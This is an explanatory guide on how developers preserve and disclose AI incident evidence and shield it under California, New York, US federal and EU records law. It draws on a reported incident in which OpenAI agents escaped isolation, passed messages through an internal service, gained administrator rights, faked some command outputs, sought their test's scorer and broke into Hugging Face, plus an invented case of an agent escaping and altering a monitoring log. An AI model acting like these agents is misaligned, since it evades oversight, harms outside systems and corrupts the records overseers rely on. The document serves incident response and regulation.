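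Elicitation effort is harder to quantify, but a developer can at least list the staff days, the prompts and tools that testers tried, and any extra training they gave the model. Testing time matters because finding nothing dangerous in four days is weaker evidence than finding nothing in a month. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the evaluator Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, while some outside assessments take more than 20 business days.

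Failed runs are easy to lose because a crashed test doesn't seem worth keeping. But a developer that can drop runs can make a model look more capable by leaving out failures, or safer by leaving out successes. If the developer numbers every run before it starts and files the whole list, the regulator can see whether any are missing. Charnock and colleagues also want outside evaluators to keep access to a model after newer versions replace it, so that they can repeat the runs.

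### Preserving an incident record

OpenAI's agents had been passing messages through Artifactory, an internal service meant only to supply them with software packages. When they overloaded it in early July, OpenAI took the compromised installation offline and preserved its storage, according to its technical report on the incident. OpenAI then started a new, empty installation, and agents built another message board there within days.

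Investigators later worked from a copy of that second board that OpenAI made on 20 July. By then, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that ran the board and could have changed its contents. METR thought this unlikely but could not rule it out. OpenAI did not notice the suspicious activity until 19 July, so it could have prevented this doubt only if it had already been copying the messages automatically to storage that the agents could not reach.

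The transcripts also had gaps. They recorded roughly when each run started and ended, but not when the agent took each action. METR had to estimate those times, and it checked its method against exact times that OpenAI recovered for 20 actions. Parts of some transcripts disappeared when an agent's workspace reset. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, the agent had faked the output of some of its own commands. Every case METR found was a small experiment and easy to spot, but an agent under test should not be able to write to the record of its own test.

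After an incident, the developer should first stop automatic deletion and copy the logs to storage that neither the agent nor its operators can alter. It should also save the configuration of the test environment and compute a cryptographic hash of each file. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, so a regulator can later confirm that it has the same file the developer originally saved. Collecting and retaining evidence is also one of the ten voluntary practices from NIST, NSA and CISA.

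The model is evidence too. OpenAI took the sensible precaution of deactivating and encrypting the unreleased model that had driven most of the attack. But this meant METR could not question the model or rerun the tests, and OpenAI told METR that OpenAI's researchers could not use it either. Encryption is still much better than deletion, because a developer can decrypt the model if a regulator needs it.

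An incident record should also cover the period before the damage. Agents at OpenAI had been leaving each other messages since May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym agents, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. After the outage in early July, hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and the break-in at Hugging Face followed on 11 July. A record that started on 8 July would omit every warning. Arnold and Llerena list earlier similar incidents among the things an official would want to know about.

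An employee who reports a concern rarely has access to a complete record. The most useful details to give the authority may be the run number, the date and the name of the system that holds the logs, so that officials know what to ask for.

### What outside investigators received from OpenAI

Roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. OpenAI gave the investigators 1.2 million entries from the message board, most of them fragments of files, and eventually about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Three investigators spent six days with this material at OpenAI's offices and spoke to nine of the company's researchers. They published 91 pages, and OpenAI's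 report was 37 pages long, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

The investigators did not get the full set of transcripts at first. OpenAI supplied about 80 and then some 200 more, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To see how much was missing, METR drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen concerned the attack, and METR could trace only three of those to an agent in its transcripts, though OpenAI later traced six. OpenAI repeated this check with a larger sample and put the coverage at roughly 30 per cent. It then used a simpler rule, selecting every ExploitGym run from that week with a trace of the board in its log, and provided 1,196 transcripts. The enlarged collection held a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.

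If METR had skipped that check, it could have drawn its conclusions from less than a third of the evidence, even if no one had hidden anything. A regulator can use the same method whenever it has two separate records of one event, by taking a random sample from one and looking for it in the other. The developer has to explain how it selected the documents in each set for this to work.

The terms of the investigation imposed other limits. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, which left out how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether the safeguards were effective. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report, and METR could disclose that OpenAI had done so. METR also admitted that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in had affected some of its judgement calls in drafting. A regulator with legal powers has less reason to worry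 about being invited back. A fuller investigation that traced the behaviour back to training could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, though a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts of that length, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents, using about $400,000 in computing credits. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. METR found no sign that its agents had lied but was not confident that it would have noticed.

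A filer should mark every statement in an incident report as a log entry, a person's reading of the logs, or an AI-generated summary. METR did something similar in its report, using quotation marks for an agent's exact words, curly brackets for paraphrases, and angle brackets for the parts of a paraphrase METR was unsure about.

The agents' motive shows why these labels matter. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to know how their test was scored, while early accounts said they had broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers. When METR's AI analysts sorted 100 of the agents by main motive, about 60 seemed to be after the scorer and about 30 after solutions or other agents' runs. METR had not checked this sorting carefully and thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart. But OpenAI could report as fact that the agents had downloaded four private code repositories, and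 a regulator can rely on that whatever it thinks about the motive.

### Three layers of disclosure

A filer can sort its evidence into three layers by how much harm a leak would do. The first is a non-confidential version that anyone may read. The second is a confidential report to the authority, which should be complete enough for officials to act on without a visit. The third is material that officials inspect where it is held, without taking a copy, such as model weights, source code, hazardous outputs and unreleased test questions.

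Some evaluators already work with private and public versions of the same document. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied a private version of a report that it had published with redactions.

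The public version can contain very little of the evidence. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Any non-confidential version should likewise make clear which conclusions depend on passages its readers cannot see.

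Writing the non-confidential version alongside the confidential report is easier than cutting the report down later. In proceedings that may lead to a fine, Article 9 of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission set a deadline for submitting a non-confidential version with clear redactions and a short description of each removed item.

The third layer, which holds evidence that officials cannot copy, is the easiest to abuse. Such evidence is harder for them to study, compare with other cases and use in a later dispute, so a developer might be tempted to put its most embarrassing documents there. An internal email that warned of the risk belongs in the confidential report, even if it is embarrassing. For evidence that does belong in the third layer, the developer should give the regulator a list of the items with their hashes and promise to preserve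 the items.

In the invented Larkmoor incident, suppose that the company had run Oakline's test 60 times and that the agent escaped once. Larkmoor could sort its evidence like this:

| Invented evidence | Non-confidential version | Confidential report | Inspection only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline | Dates of the break-in and its discovery | Hour-by-hour account | None |
| Model | An unreleased model, without its usual safeguards | Version number, tools and settings | Weights |
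| Oakline's test | Purpose of the test | Types of task, grading method, outcomes of all 60 runs | Tasks and answers |
| Agent's log | Kind of system it entered | Log without the break-in commands | Full log |
| Altered monitoring log | The fact that the agent changed it | Comparison of the original and altered entries | Method the agent used |
| Test environment | A network configuration error | The faulty setting and how it came about | Source code |
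| Pellan's data | General type of data | Number of records and the fields they contain | Booking records and password file |

The confidential report should include the number of runs because one escape in 60 gives a very imprecise estimate of the escape rate. If the runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 2,400 to one in 11. Larkmoor would be wrong to describe the escape as a one-in-60 event, and even more wrong to describe it as a freak event.

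Larkmoor has no right to Pellan's booking records, but deleting them would destroy evidence of what the agent took. It should isolate the records, tell Pellan, and agree with Pellan on who may open them and when to delete them. Larkmoor can move the full log into the confidential report once Pellan has repaired the flaw. If other shipping companies use the same booking software, a cybersecurity agency will need the commands before then to warn them, so Larkmoor should offer the agency an inspection on the day of filing. Oakline owns its tasks, so Larkmoor should get Oakline's agreement before showing them to anyone.

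### Ways to give a regulator access

| Method | What the regulator can verify | What can leak | Who controls the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending a copy | Anything in the copy, at its own pace and with its own tools | The entire copy | The regulator |
| Secure reading room | Original documents, with staff on hand to explain them | Whatever visitors remember or write down | Usually the developer |
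| Supervised access through an interface | How the model behaves, including repeats of earlier tests | The regulator's test questions, and some details of the model's design | The developer |
| Evaluation inside protected hardware | Results of agreed tests on an identified model | Whatever the approved outputs reveal, or a flaw in the hardware exposes | Depends on the design |

A copy of the evidence gives the regulator the most independence, but it also creates another place to steal from. Attackers have targeted even METR, a specialist evaluator. In March 2026 someone stole a key it used to run public models, and in May intruders probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security. Copies suit written reports and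 ordinary logs better than model weights, because anyone who steals the weights has the model.

Reading rooms are common in other industries, and Charnock and colleagues list the usual precautions, such as escorts, staff screening and temporary accounts that expire automatically. But a room with a screen and a stack of paper would be useless for a record like the Hugging Face one. At OpenAI's offices, METR could at first process 40 million tokens a minute, and OpenAI later raised the limit to 400 million. The model's own cybersecurity filters also interfered with the analysis until OpenAI let METR use a version without them. After leaving, METR could not recheck some of the passages it was writing about in the transcripts. A regulator should therefore agree in advance on computing power, which analysis tools it may bring, and return visits.

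Anthropic has given outside evaluators more access than a reading room would. In October 2026 it gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk-assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Evaluators who work inside a company for weeks can find documents that nobody would have thought to request, though the company can presumably see what they open on its hardware.

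With supervised access through an interface, the regulator sends instructions to a model on the developer's servers. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. Black-box access shows only the model's outputs, sometimes with its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds limited information from inside the model, such as the probability it assigned to each possible next token. White-box access is full access. It includes the gradients, which show how changes to the weights would affect the output, and lets evaluators train the model further. They pair each level with a fuller set of documents, and suggest black-box access for minor updates or low-risk models, grey-box for significant jumps in ability, and white-box for cases where the decision to release depends on the result. The EU's Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't specify which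 level that means.

Deeper access gives evaluators more reliable results but also exposes more about the model. For example, token probabilities let evaluators get a precise score from fewer runs, but a skilled evaluator can also use them to work out the model's size and parts of its design.

Information also leaks the other way, because whoever runs the interface can usually read everything that passes through it, including the test questions. Some developers offer not to keep this data, but Bucknall and colleagues doubted that an evaluator could verify this and knew of no cryptographic method that would prove it. The makers of the ARC-AGI reasoning test had the same worry, so they ran OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of questions and withheld their fully private set.

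Protected hardware is meant to solve both problems. In confidential computing, a processor keeps data encrypted in memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read it, and it can produce signed proof of which software it is running. The developer could load its weights and the regulator could load its questions without either seeing the other's. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes adding a standard interface for studying a model's internal workings without revealing the weights, and a controlled exit that limits how much information can leave. The paper describes the underlying hardware as ready for use, but nobody has yet built and tested the parts specific to evaluation.

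Bucknall and colleagues describe an earlier demonstration that could only run benchmarks and had to reveal the model's architecture to the evaluator. Charnock and colleagues add that its protected environments needed all parties online at once, and that such privacy tools must become more efficient before developers can rely on them for very large models. A regulator should probably plan on using reading rooms and interfaces for an incident in March 2027.

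### Delivering files to the Commission

The EU's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, in force since August 2026, sets out how to send documents to the Commission when it is evaluating a general-purpose model or considering a fine. Under Article 14, companies normally send them digitally, with at least one qualified electronic signature. This is the strictest kind of signature in EU law and requires a certified provider to have checked the signer's identity, so a company should arrange one well before it has anything to file. If digital delivery is impossible or exceedingly difficult, the company may use registered mail or, failing that, deliver the documents by hand.

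A digital file counts as received on the day the Commission sends an acknowledgement, which may be later than the day it arrived. It does not count as received if any part will not open, if the Commission cannot verify the signature, or if it contains "viruses, malware or other threats". In those cases, the Commission must tell the sender promptly and allow a reasonable time to fix the problem.

Evidence of hacking can break the malware rule, because the log of an agent that broke into a server may contain working attack code that could set off a virus scanner. Locking the file with a password could make it unusable, which is another ground for treating it as not received. It is safer to send a report without the attack code, include the hashes of the dangerous files, and ask the AI Office how it wants to examine them.

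It is unclear whether Article 14 governs an ordinary incident report. The regulation's stated subject is evaluations and fining proceedings, but the article refers to any information sent to the Commission. In the invented case, Larkmoor's first EU report is due on Monday 8 March 2027. California is nine hours behind Brussels then, so a report sent at 9 am in California arrives at 6 pm in Brussels. The Commission may not acknowledge it until Tuesday, so Larkmoor should send it by Sunday night.

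### When the Commission asks for the model

Article 2 covers cases where documents are not enough. If the Commission decides to evaluate a model under the AI Act, it can request access to the model through an interface or from inside the company, or access to the source code, the weights and the servers that host the model. It can also ask to inspect and change the state of the system while using it. Its access may match or exceed that of the provider's own employees. The request must fit the purpose of the evaluation and specify the technical means, the conditions and the time limit. It may also set a minimum speed, so that a provider cannot comply by offering an interface too slow for testing. Anthropic's arrangement with METR looks similar, but Anthropic offered it voluntarily, whereas a provider that declines a request under Article 2 risks a fine.

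The Commission may also require the provider to switch off any logging that could record the Commission's access, to the extent necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. One reason is that logs could expose the test questions, a risk that also worried ARC-AGI's makers. A developer that knows the scoring method can also improve the score without making the model safer. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that recognised the official emissions test and changed how the engine controls behaved. An AI developer would not need such software, since it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout.

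But the provider has good reasons to keep its logs. Monitoring alerts first drew OpenAI's attention to its agents in June and July, though staff misjudged them, and the transcripts later let investigators reconstruct the attack. The Commission may well want to test a model's hacking skills with its safeguards off, the conditions under which OpenAI's agents escaped. If the logs were off too, an escape could go unnoticed for longer, and nobody could fully reconstruct it afterwards. An intruder who stole a Commission official's login could also copy the weights without leaving a trace.

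Bucknall and colleagues call this kind of conflict a mutual privacy problem, which exists when each side requires some of what the other wants to keep private. Here, the evaluator needs access to the weights that the model's owner wants to protect, and the owner needs assurance that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits. The most direct way to get that assurance is to watch the evaluator's activity, which would reveal the test. One remedy they suggest is a neutral intermediary that sees everything and tells each side only what it needs to know. They expect this to be politically difficult because developers would have to give up some control.

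The words "to the extent necessary" allow a more modest compromise. The Commission needs to hide the prompts, outputs and test files, so the provider could stop recording those while the Commission keeps its own full transcript. The provider mainly needs to know who logged in, whether anything connected to the outside world and whether anyone read the weight files, so it could keep recording that. The separation is imperfect because the provider can still get hints about the type of test from the timing and volume of traffic. If that is a serious concern, the two sides could encrypt the security log so that neither can open it alone, and agree to open it if an alarm goes off.

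Article 2 does not require the Commission to keep a substitute log or settle who is responsible if a model escapes while the provider's logging is off. Experts appointed by the Commission must follow security protocols, but those protect the provider's secrets and would not necessarily catch an escaping model. Since the Commission must specify the conditions of access in its decision, a provider should raise these points before the decision is final.

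Secrecy can also make the evaluation worse. After METR, then called ARC, tested one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a provider can give most of that help in advance by sharing more information about the model. If the Commission repeated Oakline's test in the invented case, Larkmoor could explain beforehand how to get the best performance from its model, then watch only the network boundary while the test ran.

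## Keeping the file out of public-records releases

Once an authority holds a filing, anyone can request it, but two kinds of exemption may keep it from release. A class exemption excludes a whole type of report from the public-records law, so the official handling the request only has to check the document's type. A general exemption protects a kind of information, such as trade secrets, wherever it appears, but someone has to claim and defend the exemption document by document, often line by line. California and New York have class exemptions for some AI reports, while the US federal government and the European Union rely mostly on general ones.

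Either kind of exemption usually lets an authority refuse a request but does not require it to, so an official can often release an exempt document unless a separate secrecy law forbids it.

### The California exemption

SB 53, in AGORA's copy, exempts three kinds of document from the California Public Records Act:

- a report of a critical safety incident submitted to Cal OES under the law's reporting section;
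- a report of a large developer's assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use;
- a report made under the law's whistleblower chapter by one of the safety employees it protects.

The exemption covers the whole report, so the filer doesn't have to mark paragraphs or prove that release would help a competitor. California's constitution requires the legislature to justify limits on public access. For this exemption, the legislature said that these documents may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The constitution also requires courts to read such limits narrowly, so a document that only arguably fits the list may not be protected.

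The hardest case is a report of an event that turns out not to be a critical safety incident. California officials thought the Hugging Face breach fell below the threshold, so a requester could argue that a report about it was never "a report of a critical safety incident". The literal wording supports that argument, but a judge might well protect a good-faith report anyway, because developers would otherwise have a reason to stay silent whenever they were unsure. In August 2026 OpenAI called for SB 53 to require monitoring of models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass another company's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. That requirement would resolve this problem only if the legislature also added such conduct to the definition of a critical safety incident.

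Later documents are another weak point. An amended report should have the same protection as the original, and an attachment filed with the report is probably part of it. The law doesn't mention emailed answers to an official's questions, slide decks or call notes. There may soon be many of these, since *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California must make sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents. A developer can reduce the risk by sending every later document through the portal as an amendment to the report.

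If that fails, the Public Records Act has general exemptions for records of complaints to Cal OES, records of its investigations, and trade secrets. It also has a catch-all exemption for cases where the public interest in secrecy clearly outweighs the public interest in release.

Cal OES and the Attorney General may send copies of incident reports and employee reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. A state agency that receives a copy can rely on the same exemption, but the Legislature has its own records law, which SB 53 does not mention, and a federal agency applies federal law. In California, sharing an exempt record with another government agency does not waive the exemption if the recipient agrees to keep the record confidential, so a filer should ask Cal OES to get that agreement in writing.

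### The New York exemption

New York's exemption covers incident reports and reports of internal-use risk assessments, but not employee reports. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) also exempts from the state's Freedom of Information Law any report that the state's AI office passes to another governmental entity. California has no such rule. The exemption covers a copy at another New York agency, but New York cannot exempt a copy held in Washington or Sacramento.

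The exemption refers to internal-use assessments under section 1421, but the duty to send summaries of them is in section 1422. A requester could argue from this mismatch that the summaries are not exempt. A court would probably still protect them, since it is hard to see what else the legislature had in mind.

Some filings fall outside the exemption. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1428 Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), large developers must file a disclosure statement to operate in New York and renew it every two years or when ownership of the model changes. Section 1422 does not exempt these statements. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) shows that the office may also consider requiring further information after an incident. The exemption for incident reports covers only those submitted under section 1422, so a follow-up report under a new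 rule might not qualify.

For these documents, a company would have to rely on New York's general exemption for trade secrets and information whose release would cause commercial harm. It should claim the exemption in writing when it files. If someone later requests a document, the agency must notify the company and give it ten business days to justify the claim.

### Exemption 4 and the Argus Leader case

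The federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) has nine exemptions. Exemption 4, which matters most to companies, protects trade secrets and confidential "commercial or financial information" that the government obtained from a person, including a company.

In 2011 the *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received in food stamps. The department refused to tell it. Courts then generally required evidence that release would cause substantial competitive harm. After a trial, the judge found too little evidence of such harm and ordered disclosure. The department did not appeal, but a grocery trade association joined the case and took it to the Supreme Court.

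In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court dropped the competitive-harm test. It held that information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and provides it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The retailers whose data was at issue met both conditions, so the Court did not decide whether information loses its protection if the government gives no assurance.

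The Justice Department answered this question in guidance to agencies later that year. An assurance can be express, such as a line on the reporting form, or implied by how the agency has treated similar filings. Information can generally still qualify if the agency gave no indication either way, but usually not if the agency had indicated that it would publish it. The guidance does not bind judges, so a developer that reports voluntarily to CAISI, the AI centre at NIST, should get a written promise of confidentiality before it sends anything.

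The information must also be commercial. In *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. Department of Justice* (2023), the federal appeals court in Washington considered a Bureau of Prisons decision to withhold the names of companies that supplied an execution drug. The court held that information must be commercial in itself, and that the possible business consequences of releasing it are not enough. A developer's prompts, tools and training methods should pass this test, but the bare fact that its agent broke into a server might not, even if the news would hurt sales.

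Results that the government produces itself are harder to protect under Exemption 4. If NIST tests a model, the scores do not come "from a person", although parts of NIST's report that reveal information supplied by the developer may still qualify.

### Foreseeable harm

Under a 2016 amendment to FOIA, an agency may withhold exempt information only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits release. The amendment came too late to affect the newspaper's 2011 request.

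Courts have disagreed about what that interest is under Exemption 4. A federal judge in California held in 2019 that it is privacy itself. Any release destroys privacy, so on that view the requirement adds almost nothing. A federal judge in Washington, also in 2019, required an explanation of how release would cause genuine harm to the company's economic or business interests. The federal appeals court in New York took a similar view in *Seife v. Food and Drug Administration* (2022), a case about records from a drug's approval. It held that Exemption 4 protects the filer's commercial or financial interests, and found that the agency had shown how competitors could use the information.

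The second view restores some of what the Supreme Court removed in *Argus Leader*. A filer cannot know which court will hear a dispute, so it should write its substantiation to satisfy the stricter view. Suppose Oakline, in the invented case, spent eight months writing its hacking test. It would have a weak claim if it said only that "release would harm Oakline's competitive position," and a much better one if it explained that developers could train on the published tasks, after which Oakline could no longer sell the test.

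### Dangerous information without commercial value

FOIA does not exempt information simply because it is dangerous. For years, agencies used Exemption 2, which covers internal personnel rules, to withhold material that someone could misuse. The Supreme Court ended this in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011). The Navy had refused to release maps and data showing how far an explosion at a weapons store would reach. The Court accepted that the Navy's security concern was serious, but held that Exemption 2 covers only matters such as hiring, pay and discipline.

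This gap matters a great deal for AI evidence because the developer may have no commercial interest in, for example, a model's correct instructions for making a pathogen. The government could classify the instructions in some circumstances. Other exemptions cover certain law-enforcement records, but NIST is not a law-enforcement agency.

The safest course is not to hand over a copy. The Supreme Court held in *Department of Justice v. Tax Analysts* (1989) that FOIA covers documents that an agency has created or obtained and that it controls. If officials read hazardous outputs at the developer's office and leave without them, the outputs should normally stay outside FOIA. The officials' notes are still agency records, so they shouldn't copy hazardous instructions into them.

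### Exemption 3 and the bills in Congress

Exemption 3 applies when another statute requires an agency to withhold certain information or sets specific criteria for withholding it. Congress can use this exemption to create a class exemption. Any such statute passed after 28 October 2009 must cite Exemption 3 by its section number, so a general promise of confidentiality is not enough.

An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) is an example of wording that works. It requires notices sent to the Attorney General or the Federal Trade Commission to be "withheld, without discretion, from the public" under Exemption 3, which it cites by provision number. It also covers information derived from a notice if that information would reveal the notice's substance, which addresses much of the follow-up problem in the California law.

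No comparable statute specifically covers AI incident reports. Other laws protect some cybersecurity and infrastructure information, but a developer has to qualify for them. The main proposal in Congress is *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), published by Rep. Trahan's office. It would create a confidential reporting channel, with access limited to those who need to know. According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, it would also exempt assessment reports and their supporting materials from FOIA. Those reports cover reviews by licensed outside verifiers, so incident reports would need an equally explicit exemption, though the confidential channel would at least provide the assurance of privacy discussed in *Argus Leader*.

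The bill would also let state attorneys general opt in to receive incident reports, which could make copies subject to many different state records laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported on 29 November that the bill's sponsors were rewriting its clause on state law and that no full text had been released yet. The current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce the bill.

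### The Trade Secrets Act

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose trade secrets and many other kinds of confidential business information unless the law authorises it. An employee who violates the Act loses their job and faces a fine, up to a year in prison, or both. The D.C. Circuit held in *CNA Financial v. Donovan* (1987) that the Act covers at least everything in Exemption 4.

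Exemption 4 by itself lets an agency choose to release a company's confidential information, but the Trade Secrets Act generally forbids the release unless a statute or valid regulation authorises it. The same court held that the Act is not an Exemption 3 statute, so a filer still has to show that its information is confidential and commercial. The Act does not apply to Cal OES staff, who work for the state.

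### Notice to the filer and suits to block release

Executive Order 12600, which President Reagan signed in 1987, requires federal agencies to notify a company before they release information that it has marked as confidential. They must also notify it about unmarked information if they have reason to believe release could cause substantial competitive harm. The company gets a reasonable time to object. If the agency disagrees, it must explain why in writing and give the planned release date. The agency doesn't have to notify the company if it has already decided to withhold the information or if the information is already public.

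The Commerce Department, which includes NIST, allows seven working days for an objection and another seven between its final notice and release. The objection period is short for a company that first has to find the engineer who knows why a setting is sensitive.

The notice goes to whoever submitted the file, even if the sensitive information belongs to someone else. In the invented case, NIST would write to Larkmoor about a report that describes a weakness in Pellan's booking system, and might never contact Pellan. So Pellan should get Larkmoor to promise in writing to forward any notice the same day.

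A company that loses its objection can file a reverse-FOIA suit to stop the release. The legal basis for these suits is *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979). Chrysler had given the government reports on its workforce and affirmative-action plans, and sued when the Defense Logistics Agency decided to release some of them. The Supreme Court held that FOIA's exemptions do not themselves forbid disclosure and that the Trade Secrets Act gives companies no direct right to sue. But it allowed companies to challenge a release under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside agency decisions that violate the law, including the Trade Secrets Act.

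These suits sometimes succeed. In 1999 McDonnell Douglas stopped NASA from releasing itemised prices in a contract for launching satellites, because competitors could have used them to underbid the company. The judge normally considers only the record the agency had when it made its decision, so a company can't save its best evidence for court. It also has to sue before the release date.

California is less favourable to the filer. The Public Records Act doesn't generally require notice, and a state appeals court held in *Marken v. Santa Monica-Malibu Unified School District* (2012) that someone can sue to prevent a release only when another law prohibits it. The need-to-know limit in SB 53 would support such a suit over an internal-use summary. It doesn't apply to incident reports, so the company would need another ground for those, such as trade-secret law.

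### Article 78 and EU access to documents

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission and everyone else involved in applying the Act to keep the information they obtain confidential. It protects trade secrets, including source code, as well as investigations, legal proceedings and security interests. Other provisions of the Act extend this duty to documents from developers of general-purpose models.

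Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality*, authorities may also request only data that is strictly necessary and must delete it once they no longer need it. An authority cannot release a file it has properly deleted, so a developer should ask for written confirmation of the deletion when a case closes.

Article 78 limits public disclosure but does not rule it out. Its confidentiality duty applies "in accordance with Union or national law", which includes Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's public-records law. The Court of Justice has held in competition cases that when that law overlaps with another EU regulation, neither takes priority and officials must apply them compatibly. Article 78 also makes an exception for cases covered by Article 5 of the trade secrets directive, which protects journalism and people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest.

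Two exceptions in Regulation 1049/2001 fit most AI filings. The Commission must refuse access if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an inspection, investigation or audit, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. Courts have rejected general appeals to transparency, so a requester usually has to show why the particular documents matter. The public-interest override doesn't apply to documents whose release would undermine public security, so a log that reveals how to break into hospitals could be easier to protect than one that reveals how a company trains its model.

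The Commission must consult the company that supplied a document unless it is clear whether to release it. The company can object but has no veto. The Commission's rules have traditionally allowed at least five working days for a reply. If the Commission decided to release the document anyway, it would give the company ten working days' notice, during which the company could ask the EU's General Court to suspend the decision.

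### The presumption for investigation files

For some investigations, the Commission can presume, without examining each document, that releasing any part of the file would cause harm. The Court of Justice accepted this for files on government subsidies in 2010 and for merger files in 2012. It extended the presumption to cartels in *Commission v EnBW* (2014). EnBW, a German energy company, wanted the Commission's file on a cartel of electrical-equipment makers to help it claim damages. The Court reasoned that competition law strictly limits who may see such a file, and that unrestricted access through public-records requests would undermine those limits. A requester can still show that the presumption does not apply to a particular document, or that an overriding public interest requires its release.

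No EU court appears to have applied the presumption to a file under the AI Act, which is unsurprising because the AI Office's enforcement powers began only in August 2026. Even if someone had requested a file that month, the Commission would probably have spent most of the autumn on the request and the review required before a lawsuit, and judgments take much longer.

The case for a presumption against disclosure is strongest when the Commission is investigating a developer. Article 78 specifically protects investigations, and the 2026 implementing regulation has its own rules for confidential documents in fining proceedings. A developer might also answer questions less fully if rivals could request its replies. The case is weaker for the model reports and incident notices that signatories of the Code file routinely. These resemble ordinary regulatory paperwork more than the file of a suspected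 offender, and judges have been wary of extending presumptions too far. Drug companies also have little reason, after EU rulings on clinical reports, to assume that a whole dossier will stay secret. A developer should therefore expect the Commission to examine a routine report passage by passage, and should give reasons for each redaction.

### An invented request for the Larkmoor file

Suppose Larkmoor filed with Cal OES, CAISSI and the AI Office in March 2027, and later emailed Cal OES the answers to two questions. On Monday 5 April, a journalist asks all three for every document about the incident. NIST handles the request for CAISSI, and the Commission registers the AI Office request the same day.

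| | Cal OES | NIST | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reply due | 15 April (10 days) | 3 May (20 working days) | 26 April (15 working days) |
| With the usual extension | 29 April (14 more days) | 17 May (10 more working days) | About 20 May (15 more working days) |
| Notice to Larkmoor | Not generally required | Required if NIST may release marked information | Consultation, unless the answer is clear |
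| If the journalist objects to a refusal | State court | Internal appeal within at least 90 days, then federal court | Request for review within 15 working days, then the General Court or the European Ombudsman |

Cal OES will probably refuse to release the report and cite SB 53. The journalist's best argument is that nobody was hurt and that Larkmoor itself doubted whether the incident met the definition. Larkmoor can weaken that argument by stating in the report that it is filing under SB 53 because the incident may qualify. The two emailed answers are less well protected. Cal OES would probably withhold them as records of an investigation, if it had opened one. The journalist may get only an anonymised account in an annual report, probably in 2028. If there were few incidents that year, she might still recognise this one.

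NIST is more likely to release part of the file. If its notice reaches Larkmoor on 12 April, Larkmoor has until 21 April to object. If NIST rejects some of the objections in a notice that arrives on 3 May, it can release the passages those objections covered on 12 May unless a court stops it. The journalist could reasonably expect to get the dates, the kind of system the agent entered and the fact that it altered a monitoring log. Exemption 4 should protect the prompts, tools and test design if Larkmoor has explained how releasing them would cause harm, and a privacy exemption should protect the names of junior staff. Larkmoor made the break-in commands available only for inspection, so NIST has no copy to release.

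The journalist might also request the file from the National Security Agency, whose AI security centre receives the same voluntary reports. A 1959 statute lets the agency withhold information about its activities, so it would probably release almost nothing. That wouldn't help Larkmoor much, because NIST would still have to process its own copy.

The Commission's answer depends on what the AI Office did with the notice. If the Office opened an investigation, the Commission may rely on the presumption to refuse access to the whole file, and the journalist could then bring the first court case on the point. If the Office only filed the notice, the Commission will probably consult Larkmoor and release something close to the non-confidential version. The journalist could argue that there is an overriding public interest in disclosure because other shipping companies may use the same booking software.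 The Commission could reply that those companies need a warning, which Article 78 expressly permits, more than they need Larkmoor's file.

Larkmoor should use the same redactions in all three places. Otherwise the journalist could compare the versions and use one to fill in what another authority removed.

### Mistakes that lose protection

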